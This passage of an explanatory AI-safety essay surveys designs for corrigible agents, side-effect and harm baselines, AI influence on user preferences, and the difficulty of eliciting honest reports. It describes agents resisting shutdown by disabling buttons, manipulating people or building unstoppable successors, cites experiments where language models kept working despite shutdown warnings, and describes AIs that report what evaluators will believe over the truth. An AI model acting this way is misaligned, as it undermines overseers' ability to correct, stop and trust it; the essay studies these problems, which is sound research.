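| f intervenes to prevent a press, ignoring the result of the toss | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| f intervenes to prevent a press, using the result of the toss | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| The agent scores the whole plan as if the button stayed up | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent still collects the average value of a fair toss after every toss it loses.

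### Weighing both outcomes

None of these versions gives the agent a reason to prepare for a shutdown. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent is about to write the software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose that including a stop function would reduce its normal utility from 10 to 9, and that leaving it out would cost 1,000 points under U_S if somebody pressed the button and the machines kept running. Without the stop function, f rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent's total after a press is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. This is more than the 9 it would get with the stop function, so it leaves the function out. Soares and colleagues expect this failure to be harder to fix than managing the news.

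Jessica Taylor discusses a version that can fix it in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The agent ranks its plans by

q × E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)],

where the designer chooses the weight q. If q is close to 1, the agent behaves much as it does under utility indifference. If q is ½ and a proper stop counts as 0, machinery without the stop function scores −495 and machinery with it scores 4.5, so the agent includes it. The agent will also put off important decisions until it knows whether somebody has pressed the button, and gather resources in the meantime. The designer could reduce excessive preparation by matching the weights to the true chance of a press.

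No choice of q makes the agent's suppositions realistic, because it still plans as if the button's state were unrelated to people's intentions. The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when the button goes down. It has no strong reason to press the button, but if somebody leaves the button on the floor, it won't avoid standing on it.

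Taylor describes two worse consequences. One is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose people try to press the button half the time, and a ticket pays $10 if the button ends up in a different state from the one they wanted. If the button works, the ticket is worthless, but an agent with q = ½ would pay up to $5 for it, provided money is equally useful to it in both cases.

The other concerns what people do when a button fails. In half of its calculation, the agent assumes that the button stays up even if somebody pushes it. People who had pushed it in vain would try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. So although the intervention removes the agent's reason to interfere with the button, it gives the agent a new reason to manipulate people beforehand.

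### Planning in a world without a working button

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) bases a whole design method on the false supposition. Holtman explains that a causal model can be a theory of a world or a specification for it. For example, a model might define a player's score as the sum of two dice, and the player might throw two ones and record 12. If the model is a theory, it is false, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Holtman uses models as specifications for agents, so he can include a false claim about the world without making an error.

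His agents have two models. The "learning world" describes the agent's real situation, including how it learns, and the "planning world" is where it works out what to do. The agent with a stop button works like this:

1. It records what it observes and does. A learning system turns the record into a function L, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action.
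2. It uses L and the current state to build the planning world. This contains a stop button and people who may press it, but a press has no effect on the agent's ability to act.
3. It finds the policy that earns the most reward in the planning world.
4. If its operating mode is "go", it takes the action that this policy recommends in the real world. If the mode is "stop", it does nothing.
5. The mode changes permanently to "stop" if somebody presses the real button, if the agent has run for longer than a set time, or if its expected reward in the planning world passes a set limit. Otherwise, the agent returns to the first step.

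The limit on expected reward is there to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power.

Suppose a robot can make 10 paperclips an hour for ten hours, and people are going to press the button after two hours. The robot could spend the first hour disabling the button instead. A planner with an accurate model would compare 20 paperclips with 90 and disable the button. Holtman's agent compares 100 with 90, starts making paperclips, and stops after two hours with 20.

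Holtman argues that only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and that the button doesn't limit its reward there. He says that anyone who objects that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually remove anything that limits its reward is confusing two agents. This seems right for a system that has the two-model structure. But Holtman claims only to have removed the direct incentive to resist, and he describes indirect ones. For example, the agent might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and its model of those people might predict that threats work better once they can't reach the button.

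A similar problem affects Holtman's agent with an input terminal, through which people can replace the reward function. An ordinary planner could earn 10 points by making paperclips, or 10^10000 points by entering a new reward function. Holtman changes the planning world so that the current reward function scores all future steps, which removes any gain from replacing it. But in simulations of an earlier version, the people in the planning world had a terminal that didn't work, like Taylor's people with the broken button, and they physically attacked the agent because of it. Holtman suggests that designers could also give these imaginary people powerful weapons, so that the agent would be less willing to start a fight, though he warns that this might make the terminal agent more dangerous in reality.

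The first step of the procedure can also go wrong, because the real agent does nothing after a press, so its records contain no case in which somebody pressed the button and the agent kept working. The records can't show whether production stopped because the agent did nothing or because of the press itself. If the press itself stops production in L, it will also do so in the planning world, and the agent will have a reason to prevent a press. Holtman warns that a model can fit past records perfectly while ignoring the agent's actions, though he expects that random exploration and a preference for simple models will usually prevent this. Exploration can't help once the agent has to stay still, but his agents can start with records from earlier training runs, so designers could include some runs with a disconnected button.

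So even here, L has to come from data, but the designer has to specify that a press changes nothing, because in the real world a press does change things.

Holtman's design doesn't solve the problem of successors. The agent is unlikely to put a stop button into a machine it builds, because the button would be useless in the planning world. Holtman describes the general problem as unsolved. In the discussion of *A shutdown problem proposal*, Wentworth argued that an agent with an earlier Holtman design would build successors that resist shutdown. He suspected a mistake in Holtman's proof but hadn't found it. A defender replied that the agent is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable successors, and that in Holtman's simulation it doesn't build resistant ones. But indifference is a weak safeguard if unstoppable successors take even slightly fewer resources to build.

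### Two subagents, or one supposition about people

*A shutdown problem proposal*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, deals with successors by splitting the agent in two. One subagent maximises U_N and plans as if nobody will press the button, while the other maximises U_S and plans as if somebody will. If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead. Each is sure that the button will end up in the state it plans for, so they agree to give full control to whichever turns out to be right. Until then, the second subagent would presumably veto building any machine that couldn't be stopped. Both also want an accurate reading of the button, so Wentworth expects any copies they make to respect the signal.

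Wentworth, Lorell and commenters on their post pointed out several weaknesses:

- The AI would accept the same bad bets as Taylor's agent.
- If "do nothing" is the default action, the shutdown subagent may veto everything else.
- Neither subagent has a reason to let people reach the button, and both might be happy to see it sealed in a vault.
- For longer runs, the proposal needs a subagent for each moment at which somebody might first press the button. A subagent that expects a shutdown at the second step might veto an investment that costs 1 point now and returns 10 at every later step. Wentworth replied that this depends on what the shutdown utility function values.

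The vault problem arises because the intervention is on the button. In *Stop button*, tailcalled intervenes one step earlier, on whether anybody tries to press it. The AI's utility is B_s + V_f. B_s is high if the AI would shut down supposing that a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value of its normal goal supposing that nobody tried. Sealing the button in a vault lowers B_s because people couldn't use it. The AI would lower V_f by pressing the button itself. It gains nothing by frightening people into pressing the button, because both terms already stipulate what people try to do.

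This gives the AI a reason, possibly too strong, to keep the button within reach and people alive to use it. tailcalled expects it to monitor people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button, and admits that it might keep them alive in conditions worse than death. The successor problem also returns in one of tailcalled's scenarios, where the AI stops when told to, but its drones carry on and kill everybody, and both terms are still high.

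A critic in the *Stop button* discussion doubted that training could produce such an agent, because during training something outside the agent determines whether people want to stop it, and after deployment nothing does. A capable system might notice the difference and conclude that its training no longer applies. tailcalled answered that supposing people want to press the button changes nothing if they already do. That is a good defence of the formula, but the critic was asking what a system would learn from being trained on it, which can't be determined from the formula alone. In a follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled proposed rewarding the AI for a causal connection instead of for the outcomes it produces.

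### A supposition the agent could test

In a more recent proposal, the agent supposes something that it could actually bring about. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the agent an option to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. The reward for each action is the value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, and it gives no weight to anything later.

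In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. One square on the direct route may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Suppose that reaching the target directly is worth 10, that the detour to the button costs 2, that the request comes half the time, and that δ is 0.1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
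| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The original goal favours refusing. The transformed goal favours going directly and accepting, even though the agent knows it may never arrive. The agent doesn't need a false belief about the button, because the 10 is a genuine forecast of what would happen if it refused. Designers could check such forecasts in training by letting the agent refuse. But their decision to reward the agent according to that forecast, rather than what happens, can't come from data.

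Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance up to the first update request, provided, among other things, that an agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. The result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* doesn't rule this out, since it applies to agents that give some weight to future rewards. The method has to be extended to cover successors, and Hudson provides that extension too.

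The weak point is the assumption that refusing an update has no downside for the agent. If people would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the forecast includes the power cut, and actions that prevent people from cutting the power become more valuable. This is Taylor's problem with the bombs again. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so has no downside, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the update system always leaves the agent worse off.

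### What a false premise costs

Some of the drawbacks are ordinary inefficiency. A crane controller that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to move a load in short, safe stages, so pressing the button may leave the load hanging. With Taylor's weights or a second subagent, the controller can plan for a shutdown, but it may then prepare too much for one that is very unlikely.

Stranger suppositions have less predictable effects. Thornley's proposal, as Hudson describes it, has the agent compare only histories of the same length, so that it has no incentive to postpone a shutdown. A commenter on *The shutdown problem*, a post about this approach, objects that the approach can require "seriously entertaining insane conditionals", such as people leaving an AI running after it has done something egregiously bad. A model learned from real behaviour has little evidence about such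 cases, so the designer can specify the supposition without knowing what the agent will infer from it.

Whether the premise survives further training depends on where the designer puts it. In Holtman's agent, it is in the program that builds the planning world, so more data will improve L without restoring the missing effect of the button. Most current systems don't have a separate planning world. Holtman thinks that training an ordinary reinforcement learner to imitate one of his agents might take impractically long. If it worked, the premise would be only a learned habit, and further training on real episodes, in which a press stops the agent from collecting reward, would reward the agent for abandoning it. In the earlier padlock case, retraining on the model's own actions corrected its false forecasts, and it could correct useful ones in the same way. One participant in the discussion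 of Wentworth and Lorell's proposal said that a central remaining problem was how to make an agent that doesn't override its "hard-coded false beliefs".

*“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that special exceptions to an AI's problem-solving are more fragile than a unified set of dispositions. The objection is strongest against designs that rely on the agent not noticing something. It is weaker against Hudson's design, where the agent can know everything about the button and still prefer to accept a shutdown, although further training could change that preference too.

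Designers might not need these technical solutions. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that they greatly reduce performance, and that knowing more about how much AI systems resist shutdown, and why, would help to show whether the loss is worth accepting. He reviews an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept working on maths problems 88% to 95% of the time after a warning that the next request would shut them down. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

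These results suggest that some of the resistance came from confusion about which instruction took priority, and explaining the priority takes much less work than redesigning a planner. But nothing important depended on the maths problems, so the experiments don't show what an agent would do if it understood the instruction perfectly and had a strong reason to ignore it, which is the case that worried Soares and colleagues.

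Hudson's definition of corrigibility suggests a more direct test. It requires that guaranteeing an agent's goal will survive any authorised update never changes which actions are best for the agent. Designers could run the same task once with a connected button and once with a disconnected one, tell the agent which it has, and compare what it does before anybody presses the button. An agent that planned on the intended premise would behave the same in both runs, while one that had lost the premise might start by interfering with the connected button.

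## Choosing the comparison for side effects, harm and changed preferences

Holtman's agent plans in an altered model so that it has no reason to guard its off switch. Designers also have to choose a supposition when they want an AI to avoid needless damage. Nobody can list everything that a household robot shouldn't break, so some researchers add a general penalty for changing things. The penalty depends on a baseline, the course of events that the agent compares with what actually happened. In the resistor circuit, the planner caused 1 mW or 2 mW of heat depending on the baseline. When the planner is penalized for its effects, its actions depend on the baseline too.

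### A vase on a conveyor belt

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested such penalties in small simulated worlds. In one of them, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The designers want the agent to take the vase off the belt and then leave it alone. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off, but at each of 20 steps it also loses points in proportion to the difference between the current state and the baseline state.

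The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

A simplified penalty shows how these differ. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step at which the vase is whole in one course of events and broken in the other. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 4. The agent takes it off at step 1. If the agent puts it back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 6.

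| Baseline | Leave the vase off | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Inaction | 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Stepwise, comparing present states | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Stepwise, comparing futures | 50 − 17 = 33 | 50 − 17 − 15 = 18 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back where it will break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an unbroken vase counts as a side effect for the rest of the episode. Krakovna and colleagues saw this happen. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while agents with several versions of the penalty using this baseline scored 0.

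The starting-state baseline works for the vase but fails when something is supposed to change. In another simulated world, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tried three measures of difference, and with two of them the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it.

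The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for each change only once, so the agent can't cancel the penalty for rescuing the vase by undoing the rescue. But comparing present states misses delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just put on the belt is still whole. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen from each state if the agent did nothing more, as in the bottom row. This works for the belt but not when the agent is driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues think such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

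Undoing an effect is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose the agent carelessly puts a vase on the belt. The stepwise baseline that compares futures penalizes the agent for that mistake and again for taking the vase off. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to correct the mistake, but also a reason to undo a rescue. We want the agent to undo the damage but not the rescue, which requires knowing that whole vases are better than broken ones.

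One could try to build in that preference by penalising only lost options, since breaking a vase removes the option of having it whole, while keeping it whole removes none. With the inaction baseline, one such measure stopped the agent from putting the vase back. In a different test, though, the loss-only measures with that baseline led the agent to disable its off switch, while measures that counted every change did not.

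An agent can learn much of what goes into the table by standing still and watching the belt, although Krakovna and colleagues gave theirs a perfect simulator instead. Watching the belt wouldn't show it which row to use, or even what counts as inaction. Krakovna and colleagues mean that the agent is present but idle, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein, whose earlier proposal they discuss, mean that nobody ever switched it on. A robot that idles in a doorway blocks it, but if nobody had switched the robot on, it might never have been there. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still makes the choice by hand, going through the same three baselines and picking the stepwise one.

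### Harm compared with a default

Harm is narrower than side effects, because it requires that somebody ends up worse off. On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula by replacing "without it" with a default action:

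expected harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U_actual is how well off the person is, and U_default is how well off they would have been under the default action. Cases where the default would have left the person no better off count as zero harm, so benefits to some people don't cancel harm to others.

In their main example, half of the patients with a disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Both give a survival rate of 80%. If survival is all that matters, the expected harm is the proportion of patients who die but would have lived under the default. Their causal model gives these figures:

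| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

Suppose a patient dies untreated. A doctor on duty should have given treatment 1, and a stranger was passing by. Treatment 1 would have had a 60% chance of saving the patient, whoever gave it. Richens and colleagues compare the doctor's inaction with giving treatment 1, so the doctor harmed the patient. They compare the stranger's inaction with giving no treatment, so the stranger only failed to help. The difference comes from what each owed the patient, and no further fact about the disease would change it.

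The default also affects what a planner does. Richens and colleagues propose that an AI should maximise U − λh, where h is the harm and λ sets how strongly the AI avoids it. The two treatments have the same survival rate, so with any positive λ the planner chooses the one that does less harm relative to the default. If the default is no treatment, the planner chooses treatment 1. If the hospital's standard practice is treatment 2 and the designer makes that the default, the planner chooses treatment 2, which kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment.

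Even the factual part of the calculation can be hard to learn. The 10% figure is based on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover without treatment. If everyone with the allergy would have died anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody compared with no treatment, and if they would all have recovered, it would harm 20%. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases with any trial, as with the pill that might help half the patients and harm the rest, but how many patients the treatment would harm compared with no treatment still has a right answer, unlike the choice of default.

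In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes them to fall below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the causal structure is the same in both places.

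In their driving example, an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 to take over. The autonomous car steers into a fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. The car harmed him if the default is that he stays uninjured, but not if the default is the lesser injury. Under the first default, the manufacturer can still reply that doing nothing would have been worse. Bob also says that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him, which is partly a testable claim about his driving.

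Each group criticises the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if guidelines recommend treatment 2, making it the default, and a patient dies of the allergy, comparing treatment 2 with itself shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default doesn't have to be what the doctor ought to do, so treatment 2 can be compared with no treatment. They also object that Beckers and colleagues consider too many alternatives. Some patients who die after treatment 1 would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 can count as harmful even though it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

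I think Richens and colleagues make the stronger case, because people who ask whether a medicine is harmful usually have a particular comparison in mind. But neither group claims to remove the choice of comparison. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and Richens and colleagues leave it to the practitioner. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which extends the definition of Beckers and colleagues to amounts of harm, suggests treating a range of outcomes as neither harms nor benefits, so the modeller has to choose two levels instead of one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to estimate from an AI's behaviour how much harm it expects a decision to cause, but somebody still has to supply the baseline decision.

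### Systems that change what people want

An AI can also change the preferences by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses as its main example a recommender system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the recommender maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it gains by converting him when it can show him at least three in total. The original Bob would want it never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them.

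To say that the recommender influenced Bob, we need something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use the way his preferences would have developed if the system had always done nothing, which they call the natural reward evolution. One objective they examine scores each action by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

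Here θ is a possible set of preferences, π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and R_θ is the score that someone with preferences θ would give to taking action a_t in state s_t and ending up in the next state. Bob would not have become a believer by himself, so every conspiracy theory scores −100 and the system shows him none.

This is the inaction baseline applied to preferences. The starting-state baseline would judge everything by the person's initial preferences, and it has the same fault here as it had with the sushi. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts because its user endorsed them at the start, although he would have come to question them.

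The inaction baseline has problems here too. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet but won't pursue it without encouragement. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so an objective that uses this baseline rewards the AI for pushing him into a life he will then hate. The objective also gives an AI tutor or therapist no credit for improving someone's preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

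A stricter objective forbids any departure from the natural evolution, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it allows only inaction. Another objective requires that the person be at least as well off with the system as without it, judged by every set of preferences they could come to have. For Bob, this also allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful.

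They also note that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose Bob is a reluctant pupil, and replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he would come to love. Many people would then want the system to persist, even though the numbers are the same in both stories, just as the causal structure was the same for the two waiters.

### When everybody uses the system

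Comparing someone's preferences with how they would have developed without a system is fairly clear when the system is new and has few users. It is less clear for somebody who has talked to an assistant every day for ten years and whose friends have done the same. "Without the system" could then mean at least three things:

| Supposition | How to estimate the result |
|---|---|
| The assistant goes silent today | Switch it off for some users, chosen at random |
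| This person never had one | Withhold it from some new users, chosen at random |
| Nobody ever had one | No practical experiment; use older records and models of society |

These comparisons could give very different results. A user whose assistant went silent today would keep the tastes they had acquired from it, and might miss it badly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that an AI's personality can lead people to see it as a friend and create future demand for AI companionship. A baseline that starts from today would count that demand as the user's own. A user who had never had an assistant might have talked to friends instead, but those friends would still have had assistants. Only supposing that nobody had ever had one removes the influence on the friends, and that supposition is the hardest to test.

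The evidence could also get worse over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants that serve current preferences could anchor people to old values, and that a system's recommendations can contaminate the data later used to train it. If so, records of how people change their minds without AI would become scarcer as assistants spread.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, including with tools, institutions and the questions researchers use to measure preferences. On that view, a life without AI wouldn't reveal what somebody really wanted, because other influences would have shaped their preferences.

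So the comparison can be well defined only after somebody has specified what is missing, since when, and for whom, which makes "natural" a misleading name for the result. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what doing nothing means in practice, and they recommend more caution about influence in cases where this is especially hard to say.

### Learning the baseline from people

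One reply is that an AI could learn the baseline too. Whether waiters in a particular country expect tips is a fact about people, and an AI can discover it by watching them or reading what they write. The same is true of what patients expect of doctors and what strangers owe each other. This reply seems right but incomplete, and it means designers needn't write down thousands of defaults by hand.

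But people's ratings of outcomes aren't enough. Suppose doctors rate deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1, because they know about the allergy. An AI trained on these ratings would choose treatment 1 without reasoning about harm. If new versions of the drugs then swapped properties, the AI would use the same ratings to choose the drug that kills. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every score based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome can fail in this way. For each such score, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The AI therefore has to learn the default itself and combine it with a causal model.

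Recent work has mostly learned parts of the problem other than the comparison. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of a penalty while the system is running. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do one another favours that can harm absent teams. A penalty for such harm worked partly by making the agents less cooperative. Automatic reports that traced failed software tests to the code responsible did better, cutting the rate of harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7% while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%. The reports showed the agents what their actions had broken, but whoever wrote the tests had already decided what had to keep working.

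*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that comes closer to a learned baseline. At every step, the agent can hand the decision to a human, and the baseline is how well things would go if it always did. An agent could learn this baseline by watching what the human does. It would also help with the winding road, because a human driver would stay on the road and keep the coffee in the cup. But the baseline would include the human's mistakes, and the designer would still have chosen that human as the standard.

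Corrections may not contain enough information either. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) finds that the times when people step in don't fully specify a task, and reports better results from combining them with a policy the agent already had. For instance, someone who never stops a robot from moving their books may approve, or may not have noticed.

Language models may already have learned something like a baseline from people. *CORDA* (2026) gave models an explicit ranking of moral priorities and found that they followed it more readily when the harm it required involved pulling a lever than when the harm was more direct. People also often judge harmful actions differently from harmful omissions. One explanation is that safety training has taught the models to treat doing nothing as the safe option. If so, a designer who wants another default can't rely on instructions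 alone to establish it.

Learning from people also requires deciding which people to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whether some actions are helpful or harmful is a matter of opinion. Beckers and colleagues treat disagreements about euthanasia as disagreements about the default, so an AI that learned from both sides would find two defaults. It could report the proportion of people on each side, but that wouldn't settle which default to use, such as the majority's or the patient's.

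The designer also has to choose a date for the baseline, because an AI can change the expectations it learns from. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a golfer who has bought his caddy new clubs every season harms the caddy by stopping, because the gift has become the default. Similarly, if assistants passed on private information often enough for people to expect it, an AI that kept updating its baseline would stop counting these disclosures as harm.

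*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for pricing the risks of AI agents' actions. The scheme fixes the safe default for each action in a contract beforehand, so the operator can't pick whichever default gives the lowest price. Such a contract would also keep the baseline from drifting as people got used to the AI. But it would hold people to their old expectations even after they had changed their minds for good reasons, so somebody would have to decide when to rewrite it.

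## An overseer judging an AI's plans and reports

Designers can leave the judging to an overseer, either a person or another program, instead of building every baseline and supposition into a planner. They then build an AI that aims for the action its overseer will rate most highly, rather than for any particular state of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called such a system an approval-directed agent.

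Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks whose decision theory such an agent ends up following. The agent has to work out what score each action would get, and the overseer has to work out how much good each action would do. Either of them can condition on the action, as EDT does, or intervene on it, as CDT does. Let U be the value of what happens, R the score, a the action, and O whatever the overseer observes about the world:

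The overseer's score: R = E[U | a, O] or R = E[U | do(a), O]

What the agent maximises: E[R | a] or E[R | do(a)]

Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer can see. If O reveals so much about U that knowing the action adds nothing, both of the overseer's formulas reduce to E[U | O], and the agent's decision theory governs. If the overseer can judge U only from the action, O drops out of both formulas, and the overseer's decision theory governs. Oesterheld proves this for every pairing of CDT and EDT.

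For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time, with the usual $1,000 in the first box and $1 million or nothing in the second. If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, it scores the agent by that amount, whichever decision theory the overseer holds. An EDT agent expects $900,000 from taking only the second box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes only the second. A CDT agent takes both, as before.

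Now suppose somebody invests the money out of sight of the overseer, who sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who conditions on the choice gives 900,000 points for one box and 101,000 for both. An overseer who intervenes on the choice, and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. Either way, each action has a fixed score, so CDT and EDT agents both pick the action with the higher score.

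| What the overseer sees | How the overseer scores | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either way | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the choice | Conditioning | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | Intervening | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Suppose a causal decision theorist oversees the AI. Once the agent has taken one box, she agrees that the million is probably there, so her best estimate of what the agent achieved is $900,000. But if she gives that as the score, she will train the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to take both boxes, she has to award 500,000 points, which is less than she believes the agent achieved.

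Oesterheld advises that overseers score the agent before seeing the outcome if they want their own decision theory to determine its choices. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. An overseer who uses both kinds of information needs to make sure that its decision theory agrees with the agent's, because even occasional use of one kind can change what the agent does. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the overseer conditions on the agent's action, the agent follows CDT, and the agent can't tell beforehand whether the overseer will see the money. Taking one box lowers the agent's score by 1,000 points if the overseer sees the money and raises it by 799,000 if not. The agent will therefore take one box if the money stays hidden more than once in 800 times.

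The proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. It also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, which is unlikely when the agent is a capable AI. An overseer who knows less has to ask the AI what its plans would do and needs a reason to believe the answers.

### Honest answers and acceptable ones

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. The problem is how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem using causal influence diagrams and proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

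The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, which its developers can read too. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but nobody records it. The developers can therefore reward a correct answer about the temperature, but they can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as one that gives the value the agent thinks most probable. An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest mistake. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are the true ones. So it seems developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers.

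But a different agent, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, could earn the same rewards by giving whatever answer it expects the evaluator to believe. Suppose the evaluators infer sunshine from the temperature, and the developers train the AI only on days when this inference is correct. Later the thermometer sticks at 30 °C. The AI can tell from its other information that the thermometer is broken, but the evaluators can't.

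| Day | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and sunny, in training | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
| Cool and cloudy, in training | "Cloudy" | "Cloudy" |
| Cloudy, with the thermometer stuck at 30 °C | "Cloudy" | "Sunny" |

The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere. If the training method treats all agents that do perfectly in training alike, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, so an agent that pursues the second everywhere gets a perfect training record, and more data of the same kind wouldn't rule it out.

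A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that does perfectly in training is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose points. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by giving its honest opinion.

The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that a method may produce the wrong agent but not how likely this is. A method is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so the theorem wouldn't apply if someone showed that training reliably favours honest agents. Friedl and colleagues also leave room for methods that depend on more than behaviour, and suggest using tools that read an AI's internal states to give it feedback. The two agents in the table give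 the same answers in training, but they must differ internally.

Recovering a world model from the agent's policy wouldn't be enough to tell the two agents apart, because both know that the day is cloudy. They differ only in what they are trying to do with that knowledge.

Forecasts about plans are harder to check than reports about sunshine, because the outcome of a rejected plan never happens. When evaluators grade an AI's account of what a rejected plan would have done, they compare it with their own model. An AI trained on those grades can succeed in the same two ways as the weather reporter.

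### Asking, replaying and looking inside

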